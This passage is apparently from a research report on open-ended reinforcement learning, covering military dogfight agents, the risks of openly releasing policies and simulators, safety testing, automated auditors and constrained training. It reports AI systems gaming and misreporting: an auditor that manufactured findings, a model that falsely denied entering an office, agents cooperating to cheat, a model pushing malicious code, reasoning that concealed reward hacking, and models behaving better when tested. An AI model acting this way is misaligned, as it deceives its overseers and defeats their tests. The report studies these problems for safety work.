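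Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can improve robustness, but reply that they can also produce failures that are harder to predict once a system has moved beyond the conditions in which people evaluated it. The two positions conflict less if one separates training from use. Developers can train an agent on an endless supply of new levels, then fix its parameters and test the result. This keeps most of the gain in robustness and gives testers a single policy to examine. Learning after release lets the agent adapt, but each adaptation makes the earlier test results less reliable. Whether continued learning is worth that drawback depends on how fast the agent's surroundings change and how much damage an untested change to the agent could do.

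The attack on Hugging Face is a bad sign for another hope, that groups of agents will regulate themselves by learning to cooperate. The agents shared their discoveries, sacrificed their own chances for one another, and developed rules for pausing or vetoing actions. One veto stopped the email to the researcher. But most of the cooperation made the group better at cheating and at breaking into other people's systems.

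The most serious objection to strict limits is that they could prevent the discoveries that make open-ended search valuable. POET's walkers, for example, sometimes needed a skill learned on a seemingly unrelated terrain, and a supervisor who allowed only obviously useful terrains would have blocked that terrain. If this holds more generally, nobody can tell in advance which strange experiments a search will need, and a rule that permits only familiar behaviour will also prevent the discoveries that depend on them.

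This is a strong argument for letting an agent explore freely in a simulator, where a fall does no harm. It is much weaker for an agent that learns on real machines, because its strange experiments affect real people. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing whether a search can work without dangerous experiments by having it discover as many different policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The more policies a search can find under that rule, the less a developer loses by limiting what an agent may try after release.

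## Could people turn skills learned in simulation to harmful ends?

A limit on what an agent may try protects people only if whoever controls the agent wants to keep that limit. Someone who deliberately misuses an agent wants to do harm, and an obedient agent will help them.

Military use overlaps only partly with misuse. An air force could use the same autonomous aircraft to defend a country lawfully or to bomb civilians. Military programmes are still the best source of evidence, because they openly try to turn simulated practice into fighting skill and have published some of their results.

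### Which skills matter most

Among skills learned in simulation, pursuit and evasion are the closest to fighting. Agents can learn both at once by playing against each other, as in hide and seek. Fast flight makes both skills more effective. Autonomous drones can already fly as fast as human racing champions, though only around a course of gates.

Navigating without satellite signals matters because jamming them is a common defence against drones. The Delft racing drone did this by recognising gates in its camera images. The racing results are little evidence of whether a drone could find its way across unfamiliar terrain, which is a different problem.

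Agents that learn to coordinate could let one person direct many machines. An attack that would now need fifty willing accomplices might then need none, which would remove an ordinary obstacle to large-scale violence. The evidence of transfer is weaker for coordination, since the racing policy trained in groups of four struggled in races of eight.

### From simulated dogfights to a real fighter

The best-documented path from simulation to military use began with the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to know whether agents could learn dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator around JSBSim, a freely available model of how aircraft fly.

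*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory trained its own strongest agent. The newest version fought earlier versions of itself. Once it won often enough, the software saved a copy as a new opponent and moved the exercises one step closer to a full dogfight. The software picked skilled opponents more often than weak ones but kept a varied pool, so that the agent wouldn't learn to beat only one style of flying. The software generated the opponents, but people designed the series of exercises. Every fight was between two simulated F-16s, so the trials are evidence about automatically generated opponents, not automatically generated worlds.

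DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that eight teams entered agents, including a four-person firm. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled to keep their aircraft in the air. By January their flying resembled the basic manoeuvres that fighter pilots learn. The eventual winner was Falco, built by a small company, Heron Systems. Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes about five weeks of reinforcement learning in which Falco fought billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other agents. These agents had different reward functions and network types, which made Falco better able to handle unexpected tactics. In August 2020 Falco won 5–0 against an F-16 instructor who had more than 2,000 hours of flying time.

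The simulation favoured Falco in several ways. The agent received the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which an agent in a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. The simulator also left out a training safety rule that keeps aircraft at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. Both sides broke it routinely, but the human pilot had spent years learning to keep his distance and thought the agent exploited this. Nothing in the game discouraged near-collisions, so it rewarded a kind of recklessness, much as SafeLife rewarded the shortest route through a fragile pattern.

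Unlike Falco, the human pilot could learn during the match. In the fifth fight, the pilot moved the combat down to the minimum permitted altitude and survived longer. Low altitude was a sensible place to look for a weakness because Heron's earlier agents had flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations, though Heron had trained that fault away before the final. A human opponent with more than five short fights to study an agent may well find a fault that its developers missed.

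Agents from DARPA's programme first controlled a real fighter in December 2022, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

Dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off. Reaching this stage took 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Officials declined to treat the fights as a contest, and the programme's manager told Breaking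 Defense that asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of the testing. There is therefore no public result from the real flights to compare with the 5–0 result in simulation.

In April 2026, tests on the X-62A addressed one of the simulation's biggest omissions by having an agent find and intercept a real aircraft using live infrared sensor data instead of exact positions. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in parallel tests, the team installed an outside developer's agent and tried out safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its users.

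The latest step is a conversion kit for ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown one without any change to the jet's core software, and that a pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The next phase concerns groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. DARPA's programme manager acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat agents would perform in a real war and how far people could trust them.

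### Simulation-trained aircraft outside the United States

European companies have done something similar in less time. Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, trains by fighting itself in simulation. In 2025 it flew a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, in long-range combat exercises. A Helsing executive estimated that the agent had gained the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's experience in a few hours (European Security & Defence, *Saab flies Gripen E with AI*, 2025). Adding Centaur to the standard Gripen required no major modifications, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*.

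Saab, which makes the Gripen, has since flown its own agents in long-range combat trials. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026) reports that they practiced for millions of simulated flight hours. Helsing is also developing an uncrewed fighter, the CA-1 Europa. According to n-tv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026), Helsing says Centaur repeatedly beat human pilots in simulated combat, and the company plans the aircraft's first real flight for 2027.

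Autonomous drones already attack real targets in the war in Ukraine, but it is unclear whether simulated training contributed to their abilities. On 2 December 2026, Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, and that some designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. These abilities do not prove that the drones were trained in a simulator. Kryzhanivska also reports analysts' warnings that Russia is using its recent daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems, which would mean that some of the training takes place in combat.

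All the documented cases involve states and arms companies training agents in simulation and flying them in tests. It is plausible that a simulation-trained policy has already guided a lethal strike, but this remains conjecture, as does the idea of a private group using a downloaded policy against people.

### How much does the training method add?

Simulated training probably adds a great deal for close combat. Heron says Falco learned from at least four billion training examples, and no air force could supply that much practice in real aircraft. The Applied Physics Laboratory also built opponent agents that allow a rough comparison. It describes its best hand-written set of rules as equivalent to a novice pilot and its RL agent, which flew in the same simulator, as equivalent to an expert. But these are the laboratory's own descriptions, and more work on the hand-written rules might have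 narrowed the difference.

Figures such as "50 years of experience" are poor measures of what the training achieved, because they measure only the amount of practice, and RL agents need far more practice than people do. The instructor who lost to Falco had learned to fly in a few thousand hours and could change his tactics after a handful of defeats.

Other harmful uses depend much less on RL. Decades ago, engineers built cruise missiles that could navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps, so someone who wants to hit a fixed place gains little from an agent that excels at dogfighting. People can also steer drones themselves. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, attributing 95% of battlefield strikes to drones. That figure shows how destructive drones are, but it covers drones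 in general and doesn't measure what simulated training contributes.

It is even harder to isolate what automatic generation adds beyond simulation in general. Training against varied opponents reduced crashes among racing drones, and Heron credits its league for Falco's robustness. Both results suggest that generating opponents improves combat agents. But neither involved software that generates whole worlds, and no public study compares otherwise similar weapons with and without such training.

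### What a release would give an ill-intentioned user

Developers can release a trained policy, the simulator it learned in, or the generator that produced its training levels. Each would save someone with harmful aims a different part of the work.

| Release | What it provides | What the user would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A finished skill for one kind of machine and task | A similar machine with similar sensors, a way to find the target, and further training if the harmful task is different |
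| Simulator | Cheap practice at any task it can represent | A reward function, knowledge of RL, computing power, data from the real machine, and the work of installing the policy on it |
| Generator | Varied levels or opponents, which make a policy more robust | Everything that the user of a simulator needs, and the simulator too if the generator doesn't include one |

A policy is the quickest to use but the narrowest. The Delft drone, for example, couldn't detect another aircraft or chase a person. A policy that accepts goals in words would be more flexible, and a developer might try to make it refuse harmful ones. These refusals are unreliable because researchers have got robots controlled by language models to accept harmful commands. A user who has the parameters can also train the refusals away.

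AlphaDogfight gives some idea of what a simulator can provide. DARPA gave eight teams a common simulator and a set of ready-made opponents, and within a year the best team had an agent that could beat an expert pilot, though only in simulation. The smallest team had four people, but DARPA had chosen the teams for their technical proposals, so they were not typical of people who might misuse a simulator. Controlling a real fighter took more than two further years, several government organisations and a unique test aircraft.

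These difficulties arose partly because the aircraft was a fighter jet with a person inside. Much of the effort went into making the flights safe, and an attacker who doesn't mind losing machines could skip some of that work. Small drones are also far cheaper and easier to obtain than F-16s. Heron turned to small drones after winning the trials, and Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports that the company saw its main achievement as a training process it could apply to other problems. Expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle, because systems such as Eureka can write reward functions that people used to refine by hand.

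A generator would mainly help a user who already had the other necessary components. For someone with a working drone simulator, it could supply the unusual wind, lighting and obstacles needed to turn a demonstration into a reliable machine. It would also work with any reward function the user chose, so restraints that the original developers had trained into their own policy would not apply. However, without hardware and a way to install the trained agent on it, the user would only have an agent that performs better in simulation.

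No public study has measured how much any of these releases would help someone cause harm. Such a study could give similar teams the same harmless task on real machines, provide the released material to only some of them, and compare how far they got. Until someone does this, claims that a release is harmless or seriously dangerous rest on reasoning about which part of the work is hardest.

### The argument over open release

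Open release has already improved safety research. Outsiders have used published models to look for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 and to check Anthropic's findings on reward hacking and wider misconduct. If only the developers could run such experiments, other people would have to take their conclusions on trust. Open simulators also matter to civilian robotics, because a small laboratory that wants to teach a robot to grasp cups can't afford to build its own physics engine or to break many robots in training.

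Secrecy would also do little to stop the known military users, because Saab, Helsing and Lockheed Martin can build their own simulators and much of the know-how is public. For example, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the second-placed team's approach, in which one learned policy chooses between several others that specialise in different parts of a fight.

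JSBSim, an open-source flight model, supports both sides of the argument. DeMay and colleagues credit open-source software with letting them build the trials' simulator in time, so JSBSim helped a combat programme. But the government behind the programme could have paid for a replacement. A poorer group could not, and would gain relatively more from the same free software.

The main argument against release is that nobody can undo it. Google can close the account of someone who misuses a Genie world, but a developer who discovers a danger after thousands of people have downloaded a simulator can't retrieve the copies. The danger may also grow after release if an expensive sensor that a policy needs becomes cheap, or if other people publish the missing parts. When deciding whether to release, the developer therefore has to account for years of hardware and software changes that it can't foresee.

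This is a reason to judge each release by what it adds to material already available and by how closely it fits a real machine. A maze generator gives a misuser almost nothing, and researchers have used such generators to discover how agents acquire wrong goals. A policy that lets a popular drone follow a person who is trying to get away would give a misuser most of what they need, while researchers could study the same behaviour in a toy world. Realistic simulators of common drones are harder to judge, because the accuracy that safety testers and civilian developers need would also make them useful to an attacker.

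## How can these agents be tested before release?

Developers can't take back a released policy, so they need to find its faults before release. The usual test is to run the agent on levels it didn't see in training and calculate its average score. A high average is good evidence that the agent hasn't simply memorised its training levels, but weaker evidence that it is safe. An average can hide a few terrible results among thousands of good ones, and the new levels usually come from the same generator as the old ones. The mouse that learned to run to the corner would have scored perfectly on unseen mazes if the cheese had always been in the corner.

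### What a clean record proves

If a robot goes through 3,000 simulated levels without hitting anyone, the 95% rule used for the racing drones puts its true collision rate at no more than about 1 in 1,000, because a robot with exactly that rate would have only a 0.999^3000 ≈ 5% chance of doing this if the levels are independent. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about 1,000 collisions in a million uses. A robot that hits someone once in 10,000 uses would have a 74% chance of passing the test, and would then cause about 100 collisions in a million uses.

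A developer could easily run 3 million simulated levels and, if the robot never failed, lower the upper limit on its failure rate to one in a million. However, extra levels don't help if they are too similar to one another. If the 3,000 levels consist of 30 warehouse layouts with 100 arrangements of boxes in each, and the robot's failures depend on the layout, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. After 30 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 10%.

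The limit also does not hold if the robot's work differs from the test. Suppose the robot never notices a kneeling person, and someone kneels in its path in one test level in 100,000. It then has a 97% chance of completing 3,000 levels without a collision. If people in a real warehouse kneel in its path on one trip in 100, it will cause about 10,000 collisions in a million trips, ten times the supposed limit.

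Developers can reduce this mismatch by making the test imitate actual use, as OpenAI did for language models in June 2026. According to *the perilous state of frontier ai* (2026), the method used about 1.3 million conversations, and its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. It could not detect behaviour that occurred in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a billion messages, behaviour just below that rate could still occur about 5,000 times. Developers of a new kind of robot have no comparable record of past use to imitate.

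### Levels that separate goals

Testers learn much more from each level if they choose levels where the intended goal and a likely proxy goal call for different behaviour, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. If the cheese is away from the corner in one random maze in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 random mazes for a 95% chance of seeing even one. If they move the cheese on purpose, the first maze can expose a mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese. With thirty such mazes, testers have a 96% chance of catching even a mouse that runs to the corner only one time in ten.

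The testers should record skill separately from score, because a clumsy agent needs more practice and one with the wrong goal needs different levels.

An agent may also have several plausible proxy goals. A delivery robot that should take each box to the station on its label might instead have learned to go to the busiest station, the nearest one, or wherever the robot in front is going. Testers can vary these three features independently, which gives eight combinations. They can then fit a statistical model to the robot's choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

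This method requires someone to think of the proxy goal, and it can't expose reward-seeking when the grader is accurate. Testers need another method for that case, such as changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

### Searching for failures

Developers can find failures that nobody has thought of by using a generator to search for levels on which the agent fails, without training it further. In 2018, Avraham Ruderman and colleagues tried this on agents that could find their way through generated 3D mazes about as well as people, on average. The researchers repeatedly altered the mazes to make the agents do worse, and found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents, including some with very different networks, often failed in the same mazes.

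Such a search is difficult when failures are rare, because nearly every attempt ends well and doesn't show where to look next. In the same year, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues addressed this by studying weaker versions of an agent, which fail more often. They used those failures to predict which situations would be dangerous for the finished agent, then concentrated their tests on those situations. With a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, they found catastrophic failures and estimated how common they were many times faster than random testing could.

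It may seem impossible to get a fair estimate from deliberately unfair tests, but testers can correct for their choice of levels. Suppose a wet floor and a kneeling person occur together on one trip in 10,000. Testers run 1,000 levels with this combination, and the robot hits the person in 200 of them. The combination then adds

200/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/50,000

to the robot's collision rate, or 20 collisions in a million trips. A random test of 3,000 levels would probably not have included the combination even once. The correction does require the testers to know how common wet floors and kneeling people are in real warehouses.

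A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, because a better search might have found some. It also can't find dangers that the generator is unable to produce. If the generator is a learned world model, some of the failures the search finds may be faults of the simulator, such as a collision with a person who appeared out of nowhere. Testers should reproduce a failure another way, such as with a physical dummy, before they attribute it to the agent.

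### Studying behaviour and internal activity

Two agents with similar scores can behave very differently. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied such differences with methods that neuroscientists use on animals. Their simulated world, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares in which the agent sees only a window of 9 by 11. It has to find cows to eat and water to drink, get enough sleep and escape from predators. Whenever it dies, software generates a new arena. The reward at each step is

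0.1 × (1 + h + f + w + e),

where h, f, w and e stand for health, food, water and energy. Each counts as +1 when it is above half its maximum and −1 when it is below. An agent in good condition earns 0.5 per step, and one that is thirsty but otherwise well earns 0.3. It earns nothing extra for exploring or planning.

The team fixed the agents' parameters and followed them through new arenas. At first the agents walked in loops from the starting point, trying a new direction each time until they had seen most of the arena. Later they mostly went straight from one remembered food patch to another. A statistical model of their choices indicated that they favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. None of this was visible in the scores, and neither were major differences in behaviour among agents that could see only what was in front of them.

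The researchers also recorded the activity of the 512 units in the network's memory and fitted a linear model to predict the agent's later position from it. They fitted the model on the first three-quarters of each run and tested it on the rest. In an article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report accurate predictions at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, although the training did not require the agent to plan.

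A tester could use the same method to check whether a pursuit drone that appears to be following someone at a distance is about to cut off their escape. But the ForageWorld team had trained its agents to keep track of their own position, which probably made that information easier to find. The team also wasn't looking for unintended goals, so we can't tell from its results how often these methods would find one. And a network can contain information about where the agent will be without using that information to decide where to go.

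### Tests of physical danger

Developers can test a robot that runs on a language model by asking the model questions about danger. Google DeepMind has published a series of these tests, called ASIMOV. The first accompanied *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also used it to improve written rules of conduct for robots. ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September 2025. According to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), its scenarios come from real injury reports, including hospital records, and from the operating limits of machines. AI models turn this material into text, pictures and videos. The model under test has to judge how dangerous a situation is, respect limits such as a maximum force, and notice danger as a video unfolds.

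DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026. This test measures whether a model that plans a robot's work will refuse unsafe actions, recognise impossible tasks and ask a person for help when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The latest test in the series, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026 and covers attempts to trick a robot's model into breaking its safety rules. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5%.

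DeepMind's July announcement had no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic but included two other safety measures. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists the results for DeepMind's new planning model (Gemini Robotics ER 2), its predecessor from April, and two general-purpose models.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people nearby (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
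| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The improvement over four months is impressive, but 93.0% still means seven mistakes in every 100 cases. If a model resists 99.5% of attempts to trick it and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 500 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's intended uses, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

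Written tests can greatly overestimate a robot's safety, because a model that gives the right answer about a danger may still fail to act on it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written version, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these percentages don't predict how often such things would happen in a home.

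In September 2026, the RoboHarm test gave three models control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. The refusal count doesn't measure how many of the other trials would have hurt someone, since a model that doesn't refuse can still fail through clumsiness.

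None of this helps with the Delft drone's small control network, so its developers have to observe how it flies.

### Automated auditors

Reading thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so developers increasingly use one language model to audit another. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to improve these auditors. They planted a hidden behaviour in a target model's instructions, had an auditor question the target, and rewarded the auditor for its work.

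The auditor hacked the first two rewards it was trained on. The first was for alarming findings, and the auditor learned to manufacture them, for example by pressing the target to confess. The second was a simple pass-or-fail reward on targets that all had something to hide. The auditor became aggressive and manipulative, and announced conclusions it hadn't established.

In the method that worked better, a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. Half of the training used targets with no planted behaviour, so the auditor could not do well by always reporting one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model trained this way, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku also scored 99.6 for avoiding false accusations. The trained model had learned to run controlled experiments, changing one scenario after another to map how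 the target reasoned.

False alarms matter because most of the agents tested may be harmless. Suppose ten agents in 1,000 have a dangerous habit, and an auditor catches seven of them but flags 10% of the harmless ones. The developers then have 106 alarms to investigate, of which 99 are false. If the auditor flagged only 0.4% of the harmless agents, about four alarms would be false.

Rosu and Wang could grade the auditor because they knew what they had planted. Nobody can grade an auditor's search for a goal that an agent picked up by itself in a million generated levels, and such a goal may be harder to draw out than one written in the agent's instructions. The auditor's training did carry over to harder targets whose behaviour came from further training. But its realism score, which tripled during training, was still only 14.0, and an unrealistic investigation may let the target detect the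 test.

### What testers can still miss

Tests in generated environments can share the blind spots of the training. A team that left kneeling people out of its training generator will probably leave them out of the test too. It helps to have different people write the test generator and to start from records of real accidents, as ASIMOV-2.0 does. Even then, a simulator will leave out hazards that nobody modelled, like the Delft drone's bending cables.

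Capable models can also recognise tests. When researchers replayed the UK AI Security Institute's security exercise, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Training can also produce good test results that don't carry over to ordinary use, even if the models don't reason about being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them.

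An agent that changes has to go through the tests again, and the chance of missing something adds up. Suppose an agent gets an update every week, one update in ten introduces a dangerous fault, and the tests catch 95% of these faults. The chance that at least one gets through in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)^52 ≈ 23%.

Developers can lower this risk by combining several updates and testing the result more thoroughly.

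The most detailed public attempt to rule out hidden goals is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers language models. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely in its models. The argument draws on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could weaken more than one of them, and the report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

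In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Material that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not examine the models. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

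An argument that an agent is safe because its abilities are limited stops holding as those abilities grow. For example, a robot may be safe because it is too slow to catch anyone. If its developer makes it faster, the old test results no longer show that it is safe, even if nothing else about it has changed.

### A test sequence for a warehouse robot

A hypothetical wheeled robot with one arm carries boxes between shelves and packing stations while people work around it. A language model plans its trips, and a small neural network trained in generated simulated warehouses controls its wheels and arm. The developer tests one fixed version and decides in advance which results would stop the tests. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

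| Stage | What the testers do | What stops the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random levels | Run 300,000 simulated trips in warehouses from a generator that a separate team wrote | Any collision with a person |
| 2. Separating goals | Run 30 levels for each suspected proxy goal, such as speed, with a group of people standing on the shortest route | The robot moves skilfully but follows the proxy goal, even once |
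| 3. Searching for failures | Have a generator search for two weeks for levels on which the robot hits someone | A realistic level on which the robot could have avoided the person |
| 4. Testing the planner | Give the language model dangerous, impossible and misleading instructions while it controls the simulated robot, with and without signs that this is a test | It starts a dangerous action, conceals a mistake, or behaves worse without the signs |
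| 5. Empty hall | Drive the real robot among padded dummies on clean, dusty and wet floors | It hits a dummy, or takes longer to stop than it ever did in simulation |
| 6. Supervised trial | Let the robot work at low speed in one aisle with trained staff and a supervisor who can stop it | Any collision, or any occasion when the supervisor has to prevent one |

After a failure, the developer repairs the robot and returns to stage 1 with new levels. Reusing the old levels would be misleading, because a robot that has practised on them may pass without having learned to avoid similar dangers.

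The later stages are necessary because a model's benchmark scores don't establish that a particular robot is safe in a particular building. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, makes this point about ASIMOV-Agentic and notes that the models tested on ASIMOV-2.0 all reasoned poorly about the limits of a specific robot body. Stopping distance is a good example. A robot that moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and slows down at rate a needs

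v × t + v² / 2a

to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, that is 1.2 metres. On a dusty floor that reduces braking to 1 metre per second squared, it is nearly 1.6 metres. The robot could detect every person who came within a metre and still hit them.

In the supervised trial, the testers should count dangerous incidents separately from ordinary failures. EconoTimes reports that a DeepMind system succeeded 96% of the time in a packing trial at Mercedes-Benz, but that figure doesn't show whether the failures were dropped parts or injured hands.

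The trial would also take 60 working days to cover 3,000 close encounters with people, if the robot had 50 a day. If it hit no one, that would put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 encounters on the collision rate, provided that the encounters were independent and typical of later use. Twenty robots in the same warehouse would have 1,000 encounters a day, so the trial alone could not rule out an average of one collision a day. Any stronger assurance would have to come from the simulated stages and would depend on how closely the simulator matched the building.

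## Which safeguards and rules reduce the risk?

A fleet of twenty warehouse robots could pass every stage of testing and still hit someone once a day, so developers also need training that makes dangerous behaviour rarer and limits that still work if that training fails.

### Limits on harm during training

Constrained reinforcement learning gives an agent two scores, a reward r for doing its job and a cost c for something the designers want to keep rare, such as passing within half a metre of a person. Over a whole trip, with later steps discounted by γ, policy π collects on average

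J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] and J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t].

Training then has to

maximise J_R(π) over π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the highest average cost the designers will accept. A common method turns the limit into a price, λ, and solves

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

With this method, designers set a limit on acceptable harm and the software finds the penalty, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. SafeLife's designers instead had to guess a penalty and see what it did.

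Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points by driving through the packing area, with a 50% chance of a close pass, or 8 points by going round, with a 5% chance. Ignoring discounting, the longer route becomes worthwhile once a close pass costs more than 2/0.45 ≈ 4.4 points. But if the limit is 10%, the best permitted policy drives through the packing area on one trip in nine, because

1/9 × 50% + 8/9 × 5% = 10%.

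The limit holds only on average, so it does little for whoever is packing boxes on the ninth trip.

Safety constraints can also reduce an agent's performance. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Methods that adjusted a penalty for unsafe behavior kept roughly to the limit set on it, but their agents earned much less reward than unconstrained ones.

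Constrained training corrects an omission from the reward once somebody has noticed it. It doesn't prevent harms that nobody specified as constraints, and it doesn't teach an agent to protect people if the simulator contains none. An agent can also learn the wrong constraint, just as it can learn the wrong goal. For example, if every simulated worker wears an orange vest, a robot may learn to keep clear of orange vests rather than people.

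Penalties for side effects are meant for harms that nobody listed. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which tried one in SafeLife, replaces the ordinary reward R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s with, in simplified form,

R(s, a) − λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|.

Q measures how well the agent could still pursue an unrelated, randomly generated goal. The penalty compares Q after an action with Q after doing nothing at that moment, rather than with the world's starting state, so the agent has no reason to undo changes that people make. The researchers reported that agents finished their tasks and avoided many side effects. The penalty doesn't count harm that leaves the agent's own options unchanged, such as frightening someone.

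### Screening levels and graders

Neither method helps if the grader rewards cheating. Before training, developers can run three simple agents on every new task: one that does nothing, one that acts at random, and one that follows a known good solution. A task is suspect if the first two score well or the third scores badly. Developers can then instruct a capable model to cheat and fix any flaws it exploits. This catches only some flaws. EleutherAI's trained models exploited only about a third of unfamiliar loopholes, even when instructed to look for them.

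During training, developers should look for faults by sampling the levels the agent is practising on, rather than everything the generator makes. Suppose one generated level in 100,000 has a fault that raises the score. A random sample of 300 generated levels has a 0.3% chance of including a faulty level. But a regret-based generator keeps reusing such levels, and if they come to fill 5% of its store, a random sample of 60 stored levels has a 95% chance of including one.

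Reading a language model's reasoning is a less reliable screen. Golechha and colleagues found that when a model was trained with a common penalty for straying from its original behaviour, it still learned to exploit loopholes, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Wider misconduct was less common with the penalty in those tests, but the penalty also hid the cheating from anyone reading the reasoning.

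If screening misses a faulty task, developers may be able to limit the damage with "inoculation prompting". Earlier studies found that models told to misbehave during training did so less often later, without that instruction. This method can reduce the spread of cheating to other situations, but it does not fix the faulty task.

### Rewarding good conduct in varied scenarios

If training on cheating can lead to other misconduct, training on good conduct might also lead to other kinds of good conduct. OpenAI tested this in June 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues). A language model wrote realistic conversations that combined one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, with one of 12 subjects, such as law or health. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answer. In one, a director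 wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots brightened within 50 minutes for an important visitor, which would require a firmware update while most of the robots are working. An answer scores well if it avoids the update where possible, or tries it on a few charging robots with a way to reverse it.

These conversations made up 5% of the RL training. A comparison model trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on the usual tasks.

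| Test | Result with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|
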